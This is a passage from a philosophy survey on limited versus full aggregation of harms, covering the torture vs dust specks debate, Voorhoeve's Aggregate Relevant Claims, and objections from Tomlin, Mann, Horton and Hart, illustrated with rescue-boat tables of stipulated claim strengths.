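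The opponent can add that a series of acts may be wrong even if no single act in it is wrong. Fifty doses of a painkiller in an hour might kill someone whom one dose would help. Norcross discusses a case of Warren Quinn's in which a man receives $10,000 each time he turns up an electric current by an amount too small to feel. Each step seems worth taking, but after a thousand steps he is in so much pain that he would give back all the money to be back where he started.

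Parfit's defenders have a good answer to the painkiller example. The effect of the second dose depends on the first, whereas an extra year is worth the same to one person whether or not her neighbours get theirs. If the acts are alike and do not affect one another, it is hard to see why the first should be right when the whole series is wrong. But the opponent can still say that what people may complain about depends on the rest of the series, even if the effects of each act do not. The opponent then has to know how often a choice will come up before deciding what to do today. That is awkward for a rule about helping strangers, and a health service makes such choices all the time.

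Parfit's method does not show that enough headaches outweigh a death. Suppose that rescuers save each member of a community of 20,000 from death once, and that every rescue gives everyone else a headache. Each person would have 19,999 headaches, about one a day for 55 years, and most people would prefer that to dying. In a much larger community, nobody would live long enough to have all the headaches. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) later argued that a thousand people could reasonably reject a principle that gives one person twenty more years of life instead of giving each of them five more. A limited aggregationist could agree with him, since five years is not trivial compared with twenty.

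### Torture and dust specks

In October 2007 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked his readers whether they would prefer one person to suffer fifty years of torture or 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye, with no further consequences. 3^^3 means 3 to the power of 3^3, which is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of only four threes equals a number with more than three trillion digits. Fifty years contain about 1.6 billion seconds, so even if a second of torture were a billion billion times as bad as a speck, about 10^27 specks would be as bad as the torture if harms simply add up. Yudkowsky said he had picked a number large enough to make the mathematics unnecessary.

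A contributor to *Seq Rerun Torture vs Dust Specks*, a page on the forum LessWrong, argued for choosing the torture by trying to show that harms add linearly. In a smaller version of the argument, four people have 0, 1, 2 and 3 units of pain in their lives. If everyone gets one more unit, they have 1, 2, 3 and 4. If instead the person with none gets four units and the others get no more, the amounts are again 1, 2, 3 and 4, though different people have them. If it does not matter who has which amount, four units for one person are exactly as bad as one unit for each of four people.

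This argument assumes that there are people at every level of pain between a speck and torture. It also assumes a single scale on which enough specks equal torture, which people who believe in a break deny. And it considers only the final distribution of pain. A non-aggregationist cares about what each person stands to lose in the choice, so the person who goes from nothing to four units of pain has a stronger complaint than anyone who gets one.

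Many of Yudkowsky's readers chose the specks. Norcross, writing about Temkin's hangnails, gives a reason to distrust such reactions. Two years of torture are a large part of an ordinary life, but in a life of 32 million years they are proportionally the same as 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years. Pummer quotes Broome's remark that even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people. Bentham's Bulldog cites evidence that people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Someone who imagines a few thousand specks instead of 3^^^3 will underestimate how bad they are in total.

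Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, grants that we cannot imagine very large numbers and asks what we would think if we could. He compares two years of torture with four years of mild hangnail pain, spread across people who each feel it for one minute, then doubles the hangnail total repeatedly until it reaches 128 years. Many people are as sure at 128 years as at four that the torture is worse. Pummer argues that if some larger number would change their minds, their confidence should already have started to fall by 128 years.

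But confidence that the grave harm is worse can stay constant even if enough hangnails would outweigh it. Nobody becomes less sure that a mountain is heavier than a pile of sand as the pile grows from four grains to 128, yet enough sand would weigh more than the mountain. Constant confidence over a small range is therefore weak evidence that no number of hangnails could outweigh the grave harm.

Pummer also tests the opposite argument. Someone might think that 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than one second of torture, and 20,000 worse than two seconds. At the same rate, about 631 billion would be worse than two years of torture, but many people lose confidence once the torture lasts for minutes or hours. A full aggregationist can accept these doubts if long torture is worse, second for second, than a brief shock, since her view is about adding harms to different people and does not settle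 how pain accumulates within one life.

The better reply is that people who say "no number would be enough" are not estimating how bad a large number of small harms would be. Someone who says that no number of lollipop licks could justify letting a child die may not have pictured a crowd at all, and may think that licks are the wrong kind of thing to weigh against a death. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* points out that the usual studies of scope neglect vary the number of victims of the same ill, so they tell us little about how to compare mild discomfort with extreme suffering. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also finds the case for distrusting these intuitions unconvincing.

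The studies still show that people fail to respond to numbers even when everyone agrees that numbers matter, so people might well say that no number of small harms is enough, whether or not that was true. If so, the intuition is poor evidence against full aggregation, but discounting it does not show that specks add up to more than torture.

Distrust of large numbers also affects the spectrum argument, since anyone who follows the table has to compare a billion broken legs with a trillion sprained ankles. An aggregationist can avoid imagining such numbers by comparing one broken leg with a thousand sprained ankles and applying that judgement a billion times. But that assumes the billionth broken leg makes things worse by as much as the first, which Dagher denies.

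## How can some harms add up and others not?

Limited aggregationists need a rule for deciding which harms to add up. In one case that shaped their rules, a life is at stake on each side, so an additional small harm does not have to outweigh anything.

### One life, or one life and a sore throat

Frances Kamm imagines an agent who can save one person's life, or save a different person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. If a death is as bad as 1,000 mild headaches and a sore throat is about as bad as one, a full aggregationist compares 1,000 with 1,001 and takes the second option. Kamm judges that a sore throat should not decide who lives, so the agent should toss a coin. Under her Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, as Tomlin describes it, some gains and losses are too small to count when other people have much more at stake.

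The principle still gives the sore throat moral weight, so an agent who could cure it without making anyone worse off ought to do so. The agent should disregard it only when curing it competes with saving someone's life.

Bourguignon and Mossé explain the judgement by fairness. When two people have equal claims to rescue, each also has a claim to an even chance. If the choice between them is made to spare a stranger a sore throat, one of them loses a 50 per cent chance of living. They propose that a smaller claim may break a tie between two deaths only if an agent could weigh that kind of claim against a 50 per cent chance of life.

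This leaves room for harms that can break a tie between deaths but cannot outweigh a death. Kamm thinks an agent should save a life rather than spare any number of people a paralysed leg, but that sparing one person a paralysed leg could decide which of two lives to save. Suppose a claim counts against another only if it is at least a fifth as strong. If a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 1,000, a competing claim needs a strength of at least 200. If a claim to a 50% chance of being saved has a strength of 500, a competing claim needs only 100. A claim of 150 is then too weak to count against a death but could break a tie between two. Bourguignon and Mossé add that a fair chance may be worth more to someone than half the value of being saved, in which case a claim would have to be stronger to break the tie.

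Their explanation has a surprising consequence if a claim to a chance weakens as the chance shrinks. Suppose 200 people will die and the agent can save only one. A fair lottery would give each of them a chance worth 5. The claim to be spared a sore throat is worth 1, a fifth of that, so a single sore throat could decide who lives. Some people may accept this, since nobody had much chance anyway. Others will say that a fair chance still matters a great deal however slim it is, and that letting the sore throat decide is worse here because it deprives 200 people of one.

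According to Scanlon (1998), if one harm is less serious than another but serious enough to be "relevant" to it, we should take into account how many people would suffer each. If it is not relevant, we should prevent the more serious harm, however many people would suffer the lesser one. Scanlon did not say how to tell whether a harm is relevant, or how to combine the harms that are.

### Aggregate Relevant Claims

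Voorhoeve filled in much of this in 2014 with a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five clauses.

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim on the agent to be helped. Someone with nothing at stake has no claim.
2. Claims compete when the agent cannot satisfy all of them.
3. A person's claim is stronger the more help would raise her well-being, and the lower the level from which it would raise it.
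4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. The agent should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

Neither half of clause 3 takes absolute priority over the other. A fairly well-off person about to lose a leg can have a stronger claim than a very sick person whom the agent could make only slightly more comfortable, so the principle does not always favour the worst off. Clause 5 is ordinary addition, so without clause 4 the principle would be a form of full aggregation.

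Voorhoeve gives no figure for "strong enough". The table applies the one-fifth threshold to the strengths stipulated earlier.

| Choice | Strongest competing claim | Strength needed to count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death or many paralyses (600 each) | 1,000 | 200 | Paralyses count, and two outweigh the death |
| One death or many headaches (1 each) | 1,000 | 200 | Headaches do not count, so save the life |
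| Jones's shocks or missed football (0.1 each) | 200 | 40 | Football does not count, so free Jones |
| One headache or several other people's | 1 | 0.2 | Headaches count, so prevent the larger number |

The same headache counts in the last row but not in the second, because relevance depends on what else is at stake. A doctor who can cure either Ann's headache or both Bob's and Carol's should cure Bob's and Carol's. But if she must choose between saving Ann's life and curing other people's headaches, the headaches are irrelevant, even if there are two billion of them.

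### What a person may put before a stranger's life

Clause 4 needs a defence beyond the verdicts it produces. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, bases one on what people may do for themselves. He thinks everyone's well-being has equal value, which is a reason to add up claims. He also thinks people lead separate lives, which is a reason to compare their claims one at a time and satisfy the strongest. He wants to respect both by adding up claims without departing too far from the one-to-one comparisons.

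To decide whether a claim is relevant, the agent imagines being each person in turn, with as much concern for that person's own interests and as little altruism towards strangers as morality permits. The person's claim is relevant if, from that position, she could put it ahead of the strongest competing claim.

Suppose a man can use his resources either to prevent his own paraplegia or to save a stranger from a terminal illness. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but most people think he may save himself. The claim to escape paraplegia is therefore relevant to a claim to escape death. A claim to escape a headache is not, because he may not let the stranger die to avoid one. Voorhoeve bases this test on an idea of sympathy from Adam Smith, in which we sympathize with what a person may properly want. A man selfish enough to let a stranger die to avoid a headache does not make his claim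 relevant by wanting relief more strongly.

In the headache case, everyone who takes up this position agrees that the dying person should come first. In the paraplegia case they disagree, so no choice can satisfy all of them, and Voorhoeve adds up the harms on each side.

John Halstead objects that Voorhoeve has adjusted the theory to fit the verdicts he wanted. Voorhoeve replies that confident judgements about cases may support a principle that in turn helps to explain them. He also has some independent support, because people accept, without having thought about crowds, that a man may save himself from paraplegia.

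Halstead also objects that the test compares claims one to one, which full aggregationists reject. Voorhoeve agrees that the test assumes such comparisons matter, rather than justifying them, and then identifies which departures from them are worst. This assumption limits whom the argument can persuade. Full aggregationists can agree that nobody may put his own headache before a stranger's life and still hold, as they do against Taurek, that a group can have a case when none of its members has one.

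Julius Schönherr makes a similar point. Even if my headache is too weak to justify curing it straight away when a stranger is dying, it may still deserve some weight, perhaps a tiny chance in a heavily biased lottery. Voorhoeve's test does not rule this out. If an agent gave every headache sufferer a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim, a thousand of them together would have as much chance as the dying person. Van Gils replies on Voorhoeve's behalf that the test only has to identify the relevant claims, and that a community could have separate reasons for ignoring the others, such as wanting a rule that is easy to teach and settles conflicts quickly. These are good reasons for a simple rule, but they could equally favour simply adding up all the claims.

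The test also infers what a third party must take into account from what a person may do for himself, and Parfit questioned a similar step in Taurek's argument. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, raises a further difficulty about choices with three options. We might expect a person with a minor claim to withdraw it so that the agent can save someone's life, but withdrawing it would do the dying person no good if the agent is going to help a third group instead. Van Gils has no answer to this and concludes that Voorhoeve's account applies only to choices between two groups.

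Daniel Hausman objects on practical grounds that defenders of the principle must condemn every existing public health system, since all of them spend money on minor ailments. Voorhoeve replies that a few colds turn into life-threatening lung infections, and that taxpayers may be willing to pay more for a system that treats minor ailments, in which case the money does not come from life-saving care. When it does come from life-saving care, he thinks people object. In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans, and the public was outraged. But a strict non-aggregationist would have been just as angry, so the outrage suggests that people oppose adding up minor dental problems but does not show whether they would add up paralyses.

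### Where the line falls

The threshold of one fifth is invented, and small changes to it have large effects. Jones's claim has a strength of 200, exactly a fifth of the strength of a claim to escape death, so it counts against a death, and six people in his position would outweigh one death. If the threshold were a quarter, no number of people in his position would outweigh a death.

The threshold for "close enough" could be a difference between two claims instead of a fraction. If claims counted whenever they were within 800 of each other, paralysis would still count against death and headaches would not. But a viewer's 0.1 is within 800 of Jones's 200, so the viewers would count against him and he would have to wait. Brown finds problems with several formally precise versions of the Close Enough View and proposes a new version to avoid those problems.

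A fixed fraction also gives strange results when little is at stake. If missing fifteen minutes of football is a tenth as bad as a mild headache, as stipulated, it would not count at a threshold of one fifth. A broadcaster would then have to interrupt the World Cup to relieve one person's headache, however many people were watching. Voorhoeve's test can avoid this result, since a viewer may surely keep watching even if turning off her television would relieve a stranger's headache. If so, his test lets claims that are weaker relative to the competing claim count when the stakes are low but not when they are high, and no single fraction can reproduce it.

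Voorhoeve's test does not settle every case. He and Kamm agree that no number of headaches can outweigh a death, but they disagree about paraplegia, one of the most common examples in the debate. Voorhoeve thinks enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. Kamm thinks it would be disrespectful to save people from paraplegia instead of saving someone's life, though not to save people from quadriplegia.

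Vagueness alone is a weak objection to a threshold. Nobody can say exactly how much a person has to give up to save a stranger, and few people conclude that he must give up everything or nothing. But a vague line matters more in a principle about numbers. Suppose a death has strength 1,000 and only claims at least one fifth as strong can count against it. Then six claims of strength 200 outweigh the death, but eight billion claims of strength 199 do not.

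A limited aggregationist could avoid this jump by reducing the weight of claims gradually. Suppose that, against a death, claims of 200 or more count in full, claims of 100 or less count for nothing, and the weight of claims in between rises evenly from 0 to 1. Fourteen claims of 150 would then outweigh a death, since each would count for 75. It would take 991 claims of 101, and no number of claims of 100 would be enough. The number needed rises as the harm gets milder, to about a million for claims of 100.001, so it no longer jumps from six people to infinity at a single point. This does not answer the spectrum argument, because enough harms just above 100 would still outweigh a death that no number of harms just below 100 could outweigh.

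Van Gils distinguishes between private and institutional choices. Two people deciding for themselves might reasonably disagree about whether blindness counts against death, and neither would be obliged to change their mind. An institution has to settle the matter, because people need to know which rule it will apply. He thinks Scanlon's theory can accommodate this. Scanlon holds that when a community has adopted one of several acceptable principles, it is wrong to break it merely for convenience. A health service could therefore choose a line within the vague region and keep to it, although a patient just on the wrong side could rightly call its exact position arbitrary.

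### Groups with mixed claims

Voorhoeve considers only choices in which the claims on each side are either all relevant or all irrelevant. Most real groups mix relevant and irrelevant claims, as does the group in Kamm's case, which contains a death and a sore throat. Tomlin points out that Kamm's case could not support a principle restricted to uniform groups.

He also shows that "the strongest competing claim" in clause 4 has two readings once groups are mixed. On a global reading, an agent measures every claim against the strongest claim in play, even if that claim belongs to someone in the same group. On a local reading, she measures each claim only against claims on the other side, and the simplest local rule uses the strongest of these. Van Gils, who worked with Tomlin on the problem, proposes another local rule, sequential claims-matching. The agent starts with the strongest claim and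 cancels it against claims on the other side that are close enough to it in strength. She then does the same with the strongest remaining claim, until only one side has claims left.

Suppose a rescuer can reach only one of two boats. A claim to escape death still has a strength of 1,000, a claim to keep an arm has a strength of 500, and a claim to escape a broken leg has a strength of 125. With a threshold of one fifth, lost arms count against deaths and broken legs count against lost arms, but broken legs do not count against deaths. The last three columns show which boat each rule favours.

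| North boat | South boat | Global rule | Simplest local rule | Sequential matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death, 20 broken legs | 3 lost arms | South | North | North |
| 1 death, 5 broken legs | 3 lost arms, 1 billion broken legs | South | North | South |
| 1 death, 3 lost arms | 3 lost arms, 1,000 broken legs | North | North | South |

In the first row, the global rule would favour North if nobody there were dying, because North's twenty broken legs total 2,500 and South's three lost arms total 1,500. Once someone in North is dying, a claim needs a strength of 200 to count, so the broken legs no longer count and South wins by 1,500 to 1,000. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew who radio their ethics adviser to say that someone in the group they are about to save is dying, and she tells them to turn around. It is hard to see this as respect for the dying person. Tomlin thinks that adding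 a claim to a group should never make the group less worth saving.

The simplest local rule gets the first row right but fails in the second. Without any broken legs, South would win by 1,500 to 1,000. The five broken legs in the North boat compete with lost arms, so they count and raise North's total to 1,625. The billion broken legs in the South boat compete with a death, so they do not count. The rescuer heads north because of five broken legs and ignores a billion others, each just as bad. Scanlon rejected a different principle for failing to give equal moral force to each person's claim, and Tomlin thinks the same objection applies here.

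Tomlin suspects that no version of clause 4 can avoid both problems. If one claim sets the standard for everyone, adding a strong claim to a group can stop other claims in the same group from counting. If different claims set the standard for different people, equal claims can receive unequal treatment. Under both hybrid rules he tries, an extra claim can still count against its own group. In reply, Mann's *The relevance view* defends this kind of limited aggregation.

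Sequential matching gives sensible verdicts in the first two rows. In the third, the rescuer cancels the death in the North boat against two of the lost arms in the South boat. She then cancels the South boat's remaining lost arm against one in the North boat, and the North boat's other two lost arms against eight broken legs. That leaves 992 broken legs in the South boat, so she goes south. Without the lost arms, the thousand broken legs would not have counted against the death, and she would have gone north. Adding three lost arms to each boat therefore changes the verdict.

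Van Gils and Tomlin accept such results because, in their view, the broken legs count in the decision once the lost arms do. Bourguignon and Mossé argue that anyone who accepts them has to give up the verdict on sore throats. In their example, one group contains a death and ten severe illnesses, and the other contains ten severe illnesses and 1,001 mild ones. Ten severe illnesses balance a death, and a thousand mild illnesses balance ten severe ones. One mild illness is left over, and because of it someone loses an even chance of living. If a sore throat is too small to have that effect, the mild illness should be too. Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and two types of relevance*, takes an intermediate position in which mild illnesses can help create a tie in such cases but cannot break it.

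These results depend on the order in which the rescuer cancels the claims, which Van Gils does not specify. If she first cancels identical claims in the two boats, she removes the three lost arms on each side. That leaves the death against a thousand broken legs, which do not count, so she goes north. Cancelling identical claims first also removes the ten severe illnesses on each side in Bourguignon and Mossé's example, and the mild illnesses never count. The first two rows of the table do not change.

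Van Gils also leaves open what to do when the rescuer has cancelled only part of a claim. Suppose the North boat holds one dying person, and the South boat holds one person who will lose an arm and a billion who will break a leg. The lost arm cancels half of the dying person's claim. If the remaining half counts as an ordinary claim of 500, the broken legs are strong enough to count against it, so adding a single lost arm has allowed them to outweigh a life. If the remaining half still counts as part of a claim to escape death, the broken legs do not count and the rescuer goes north. But if two people in the South boat were going to lose an arm, their claims would cancel all of the dying person's claim, and one broken leg would be enough for the rescuer to go south.

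## Is limited aggregation consistent?

Limited aggregationists hold that whether a broken leg counts in a rescue depends on who else needs help. Critics argue that this leads to choices no consistent agent would make. The strengths stipulated earlier make the critics' cases easier to follow: 1,000 for a claim to escape death, 600 for paralysis, 500 for a lost arm and 125 for a broken leg. As before, a claim counts against another only if it is at least a fifth as strong.

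### Choices that go round in a circle

Suppose a rescuer can save the people in only one of two boats.

| Choice | Boat to save | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 3 lost arms | Lost arms | 1,500 is more than 1,000 |
| 3 lost arms or 100 broken legs | Broken legs | 12,500 is more than 1,500 |
| 1 death or 100 broken legs | Death | Broken legs do not count against a death |

She ought to choose the lost arms over the death, the broken legs over the lost arms, and the death over the broken legs. This violates transitivity as a condition on what she ought to choose. If she can reach all three boats, she has no permissible choice, like Norcross's trolley driver.

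A stricter threshold does not help. If a claim had to be at least half as strong as a competing claim to count, a broken leg would not count against a lost arm, but adding a fourth boat whose passengers have claims of 250 would restore the circle. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, considers what would rule out such chains. Harms would have to fall into separate classes, with no number of harms from a lower class outweighing one from a higher class, even if the two were almost equally bad.

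How much a circle matters depends on whether it ranks outcomes or says what an agent ought to do. Temkin accepts circles among outcomes, which Tomlin considers a serious drawback. Voorhoeve and Kamm only say whom an agent ought to help, and Tomlin sees no reason to expect that relation to be transitive. Even a utilitarian's choices can form a circle. Suppose she has a prize to award, and other people would gain 3 units of happiness if Ann won, 2 if Bob won and 1 if Cara won. Cara would also lose 5 units if she lost to Ann. Choosing between two candidates at a time, the utilitarian should choose Ann over Bob, Bob over Cara, and Cara over Ann.

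The utilitarian can deny that this is a real circle, because awarding Ann the prize at Cara's expense is a different option from awarding it to her at Bob's. Voorhoeve similarly argues that mending broken legs while someone is left to die is a different option from mending them when nobody is dying. But anyone can avoid a circle by describing the options finely enough, so these distinctions need a justification. The utilitarian can point to Cara's extra unhappiness, which people with very different moral views would recognise as a harm, whereas the limited aggregationist can only point to a moral difference that her critics deny exists.

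### When a third boat changes the choice

If the rescuer can reach only the boats with the lost arms and the broken legs, she should save the people with broken legs. Now suppose a boat with one dying person also comes within reach. Under Voorhoeve's principle, the strongest competing claim becomes 1,000, so the broken legs stop counting. The lost arms total 1,500, so she should save that boat instead. She does not save the dying person, but that person's arrival changes which of the other two boats she saves.

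Norcross tells a similar story in reverse, which Liao and Lim (2024) adapt in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*. While the rescuer is on her way to prevent the lost arms, a boulder blocks the route to the dying person. The broken legs now count again, so she has to turn round and prevent those instead, although she was never going to save the dying person. This breaks contraction consistency, the condition that if an option is best in a set, it is also best in any subset that contains it.

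No rule for choosing among the three boats can meet this condition while keeping the verdicts in the table. Whichever boat the rescuer picks, there is another she should choose when only those two are available, so her choice becomes wrong if the third boat drops out. Limited aggregationists who accept those verdicts have to defend this reversal.

Voorhoeve defends it by appealing to respect. It would be disrespectful to leave someone to die in order to spare many people a minor harm, but not in order to spare many people a severe one. The dying person's arrival therefore makes it wrong to help the people with broken legs, but it doesn't require the rescuer to help her. Kamm gives a similar answer, and Tomlin finds such replies convincing.

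Privitera argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with these cycles fails. Her objection about withdrawing a claim applies here, because if the people with broken legs withdrew theirs, the rescuer would save the people losing arms instead of the dying person. Voorhoeve could answer that what matters is how the rescuer treats the dying person, not what the other passengers would concede. But then he must explain why helping the people with broken legs would disrespect the dying person, who will die anyway.

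Mann makes this harder to explain. She thinks respect may require only that broken legs not count against the dying person's claim, so they could still count against other claims. The following case is adapted from one of hers, with lost arms replacing serious injuries and broken legs replacing headaches.

| Boat | Passengers |
|---|---|
| A | 1 death |
| B | 1,000 lost arms |
| C | 999 lost arms and 1 million broken legs |

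In a choice between two boats, the rescuer should choose C over A because of the lost arms alone, and C over B because a million broken legs far outweigh one more lost arm. But under Voorhoeve's principle the broken legs do not count, because someone in A is dying, so the rescuer should save B. This does not help the dying person, since the rescuer would leave her in either case, and the lost arms are enough to justify leaving her.

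Another difficulty is how to measure a person's claim when more than two outcomes are possible for them. Voorhoeve set such cases aside, but Mann thinks a limited aggregationist needs to deal with them. In the next case, well-being runs from 0 for death to 100 for full health.

| Option | One person | A million others |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full health (100) | Headaches (99) |
| B | Dead (0) | Full health (100) |
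| C | Dead (0) | Dead (0) |

Most limited aggregationists would choose A, since the only difference between A and B is that A saves one life and B prevents a million headaches. But if the agent measures each claim from the worst that could happen to that person, A satisfies claims worth 99,000,100 and B satisfies claims worth 100,000,000. All the claims are large enough to count, so the agent chooses B and lets one person die to spare the others a headache. The agent could avoid this by first discarding any option that is worse for some people and better for nobody, which would remove C. Mann blocks this move by adding one more person, who would be in full health under C and have a headache under A and B. She tries two other ways of measuring claims, and each fails in a different case.

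Her solution is to weigh options only in pairs. A claim is a reason to choose one option over another, never a reason to choose that option over all the others. If an option does not lose to any other, the agent should choose it. The agent should therefore choose boat C in the case with a million broken legs and option A in the case with the headaches.

If the options form a circle, Mann looks at how badly each one loses. She compares them to three boxers who have each won one fight and lost one, where a loss by knockout may count more heavily against a boxer than a loss on points. With the three boats at the start, the dying person loses to the lost arms with a claim of 1,000, the lost arms lose to the broken legs with a total claim of 1,500, and the broken legs lose to the death with a claim of zero, because broken legs don't count against a death. Mann's rule is to choose the option with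 the largest total claim against the one that defeats it, which here is the lost arms. The middle boat always wins in a circle of this kind, because it needs a larger total than the dying person's claim to beat her.

Brown instead proposed that every option in such a circle is permissible. Mann rejects this because it would allow the rescuer to mend broken legs and let someone die, which seems to her just as wrong with three boats as with two. Her own rule still breaks contraction consistency when the boulder falls, but only in circles. An option that no other option beats will stay unbeaten after others drop out. In her 2026 summary of her doctoral thesis, Mann says she has extended this approach to choices about which future populations will exist.

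### When adding people changes what counts

Tomlin's own objections apply even with only two groups. In the mixed boats above, measuring claims against the strongest claim in the other boat gave equal claims unequal weight. Measuring them against the strongest claim in either boat broke his rule that adding a claim should never make a group less worth saving.

The first problem arises even when only five broken legs go uncounted, rather than a billion. If the North boat holds one dying person and the South boat holds three people who will each lose an arm, the rescuer goes south. Adding five broken legs to each boat sends the rescuer north instead, because only the North boat's broken legs count.

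Even if the South boat's new passengers faced greater harms, their claims might still not count. If there were a thousand of them with claims of 199 each, each claim would fall just short of counting against a death. The rescuer would therefore ignore them all, while counting five weaker claims of 125 in the North boat.

Tomlin points out that the appeal to respect does not help here. Before anyone joined the boats, the rescuer could leave the dying person and go south to save three people without disrespecting her. It is hard to see how saving those three and a thousand more would disrespect her.

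Van Gils adds that if the rescuer instead measures every claim against the strongest claim in either boat, a group can become less worth saving because one of its members is in greater danger, without anyone new getting in. Suppose the North boat holds twenty people with broken legs, who outweigh the three lost arms in the South boat. If one of the twenty turns out to have a fatal injury, the other nineteen stop counting, and the rescuer goes south.

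Tomlin tries to repair the view with a rule that a claim counts if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim in the other group, or at least as strong as some other claim that counts. Suppose the North boat holds one dying woman and the South boat holds ten people with broken legs. The broken legs do not count, so the rescuer goes north. Then a man with a broken leg joins the North boat. His claim counts because it competes only with other broken legs, and that makes every broken leg count. If the death weighs 1,000 and each broken leg 125, South now wins by 1,250 to 1,125. The rescuer goes south because someone was added to the dying woman's boat.

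Tomlin argues that his rule about additions does not depend on transitivity, so a limited aggregationist who has already given up transitivity faces a further problem if she gives up the rule too. Rüger (2020), in *Aggregation with Constraints*, notes that many otherwise attractive voting systems break a similar rule. Under those systems, a candidate can lose because a supporter turned up to vote for her. This is some reason to think the rule is open to question. But voting theorists call this result a paradox, and the equivalent result is harder to accept in a rescue case, where a dying person's own claim counts against saving her.

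### Horton's dilemma

Van Gils's sequential matching avoids the verdicts in Tomlin's cases, but Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) argues that every form of limited aggregation faces a dilemma. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) sets the dilemma in a hospital. The case below adapts Hart's version to the stipulated strengths.

A medical team can go to Ward A, where one patient is dying, or to Ward B, where 1,000 patients have broken legs. Broken legs do not count against a death, so the team should go to Ward A. Before it leaves, porters bring 100 patients facing paralysis into Ward A and three patients facing the loss of an arm into Ward B. The new patients in Ward A outnumber those in Ward B, and each faces a greater harm.

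Suppose the team matches claims, starting with the strongest on each side. The death cancels two of the lost arms. That leaves 100 paralyses in Ward A, worth 60,000, against one lost arm and 1,000 broken legs in Ward B, worth 125,500. Broken legs are just strong enough to count against paralysis, so the team should now go to Ward B. Hart agrees with Horton that no acceptable view can have this result.

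The other horn of the dilemma concerns merging wards. Suppose there are four wards, and the team faces each of these choices separately.

| Choice | Winner |
|---|---|
| 1 death or 3 lost arms | Lost arms, by 1,500 to 1,000 |
| 100 paralyses or 1,000 broken legs | Broken legs, by 125,000 to 60,000 |
| 1 death or 1,000 broken legs | Death, because broken legs do not count |
| 100 paralyses or 3 lost arms | Paralyses, by 60,000 to 1,500 |

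Now the hospital puts the dying patient in with the paralysis patients, and the lost arms in with the broken legs. The first two rows imply that the ward with the lost arms and broken legs should win, since it combines two winners. The last two rows imply, for the same reason, that the other ward should win. Both cannot win, so any limited aggregationist who accepts the four verdicts has to give up the condition that Hart calls Weak Additivity, under which, if A is preferable to B, and C to D, then A with C is preferable to B with D.

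The table shows that a view cannot avoid the trouble with merged wards by accepting the trouble with new patients, though Horton seems to have thought it could. Hart concludes that there is no real dilemma, because limited aggregationists have to give up Weak Additivity whatever they say about the new patients. They can therefore reject every view on which Ward A loses after gaining more patients with stronger claims, which narrows the range of acceptable views.

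Hart also thinks that giving up Weak Additivity is less serious than it looks. Someone who picks the better player for every position can still lose to a team whose members play well together. Similarly, whether a broken leg counts depends on which other claims are present, so combining two choices can change the result of both. This analogy shows only that Weak Additivity can fail, and Hart accepts that a limited aggregationist still has to explain why it fails in this case.

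Hart explains this with a rule he calls Match by Closeness: the team matches each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. When the wards merge, the team matches the three lost arms with paralyses, which are closer to them in strength than death is. Nothing is then left to cancel the death, and broken legs do not count against it, so the team should save the dying patient and the patients facing paralysis. Hart thinks this treats the patients with more respect, because it is better to tell someone that she cannot have treatment for paralysis because others face something similar than to tell her that it is because others have broken legs.

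The rule needs a way to measure closeness. On the stipulated strengths, a lost arm is 375 away from a broken leg and 500 away from a death, so it is closer to the broken leg if we measure by difference. But it is four times as strong as a broken leg and half as strong as a death, so it is closer to the death if we measure by ratio.

Horton argues that the reversal with merged wards is absurd because it makes whom a rescuer should save depend on the length of her arms. In the example, one button on her left saves the dying person and another saves the three people who would each lose an arm. One button on her right saves the paralysis patients and another saves those with broken legs. If her arms are too short to reach both sides at once, she faces two separate choices, and under limited aggregation she should save the people who would lose an arm and then those with broken legs. If her arms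 were slightly longer, she could press a button on each side at once, and she should save the dying person and the paralysis patients instead.

Hart replies that the number of choices depends on whether choosing on one side limits what the agent can do on the other, not on the length of her arms. If the buttons are independent, she faces two choices, even if she can press both at once. If preventing the lost arms also commits her to preventing the broken legs, as in the merged wards, she faces one choice, even if she presses the buttons one after the other.

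This removes the dependence on arm length but brings back the problem of extra options. When the rescuer has to choose between merged groups, she should save the dying person and the paralysis patients. When the buttons are independent, she has two more combinations to choose from, and she should instead save the people who would lose arms and those who would break legs, an option she already had. The new combinations reverse her choice even though she takes neither of them. Hart's reply therefore also violates contraction consistency.

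### What each repair costs

Rüger holds that outcomes can be ranked from best to worst, but that a very strong individual claim sometimes rules out bringing about the best one. With the three boats, the rescuer could rank the outcomes by their totals, which puts saving the people who would break their legs first, then those who would lose an arm, then the person who would die. This ranking is not circular. The dying person's claim would rule out helping the people with broken legs but not those who would lose an arm, so the circle would appear only in what the rescuer ought to do. Moral constraints more often forbid harming one person for the sake of a better result, but here the rescuer would only be failing to help. A defender of this view still has to say why a claim to be saved can rule out a better outcome.

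In his 2022 paper, Hart accepts Kamm's verdict that a sore throat should not break a tie between two lives, and adds two judgements. An agent should save a life and a hundred hands rather than a life alone, but one life rather than a hundred hands. If a claim too weak to count against a death can never affect the choice, the hands cannot break the tie. If such a claim can count once the deaths cancel out, the sore throat can break the tie too. Hart therefore uses two tests of relevance, so that hands can break a tie between lives but cannot outweigh a life.

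His solution conflicts with separability, the condition that if two options are equally good for some of the people, the choice between them should depend only on the rest. The two deaths balance, leaving a sore throat on one side and nothing on the other, so separability favours curing the sore throat. Hart notes that Van Gils, Tomlin and Rüger are willing to accept that result.

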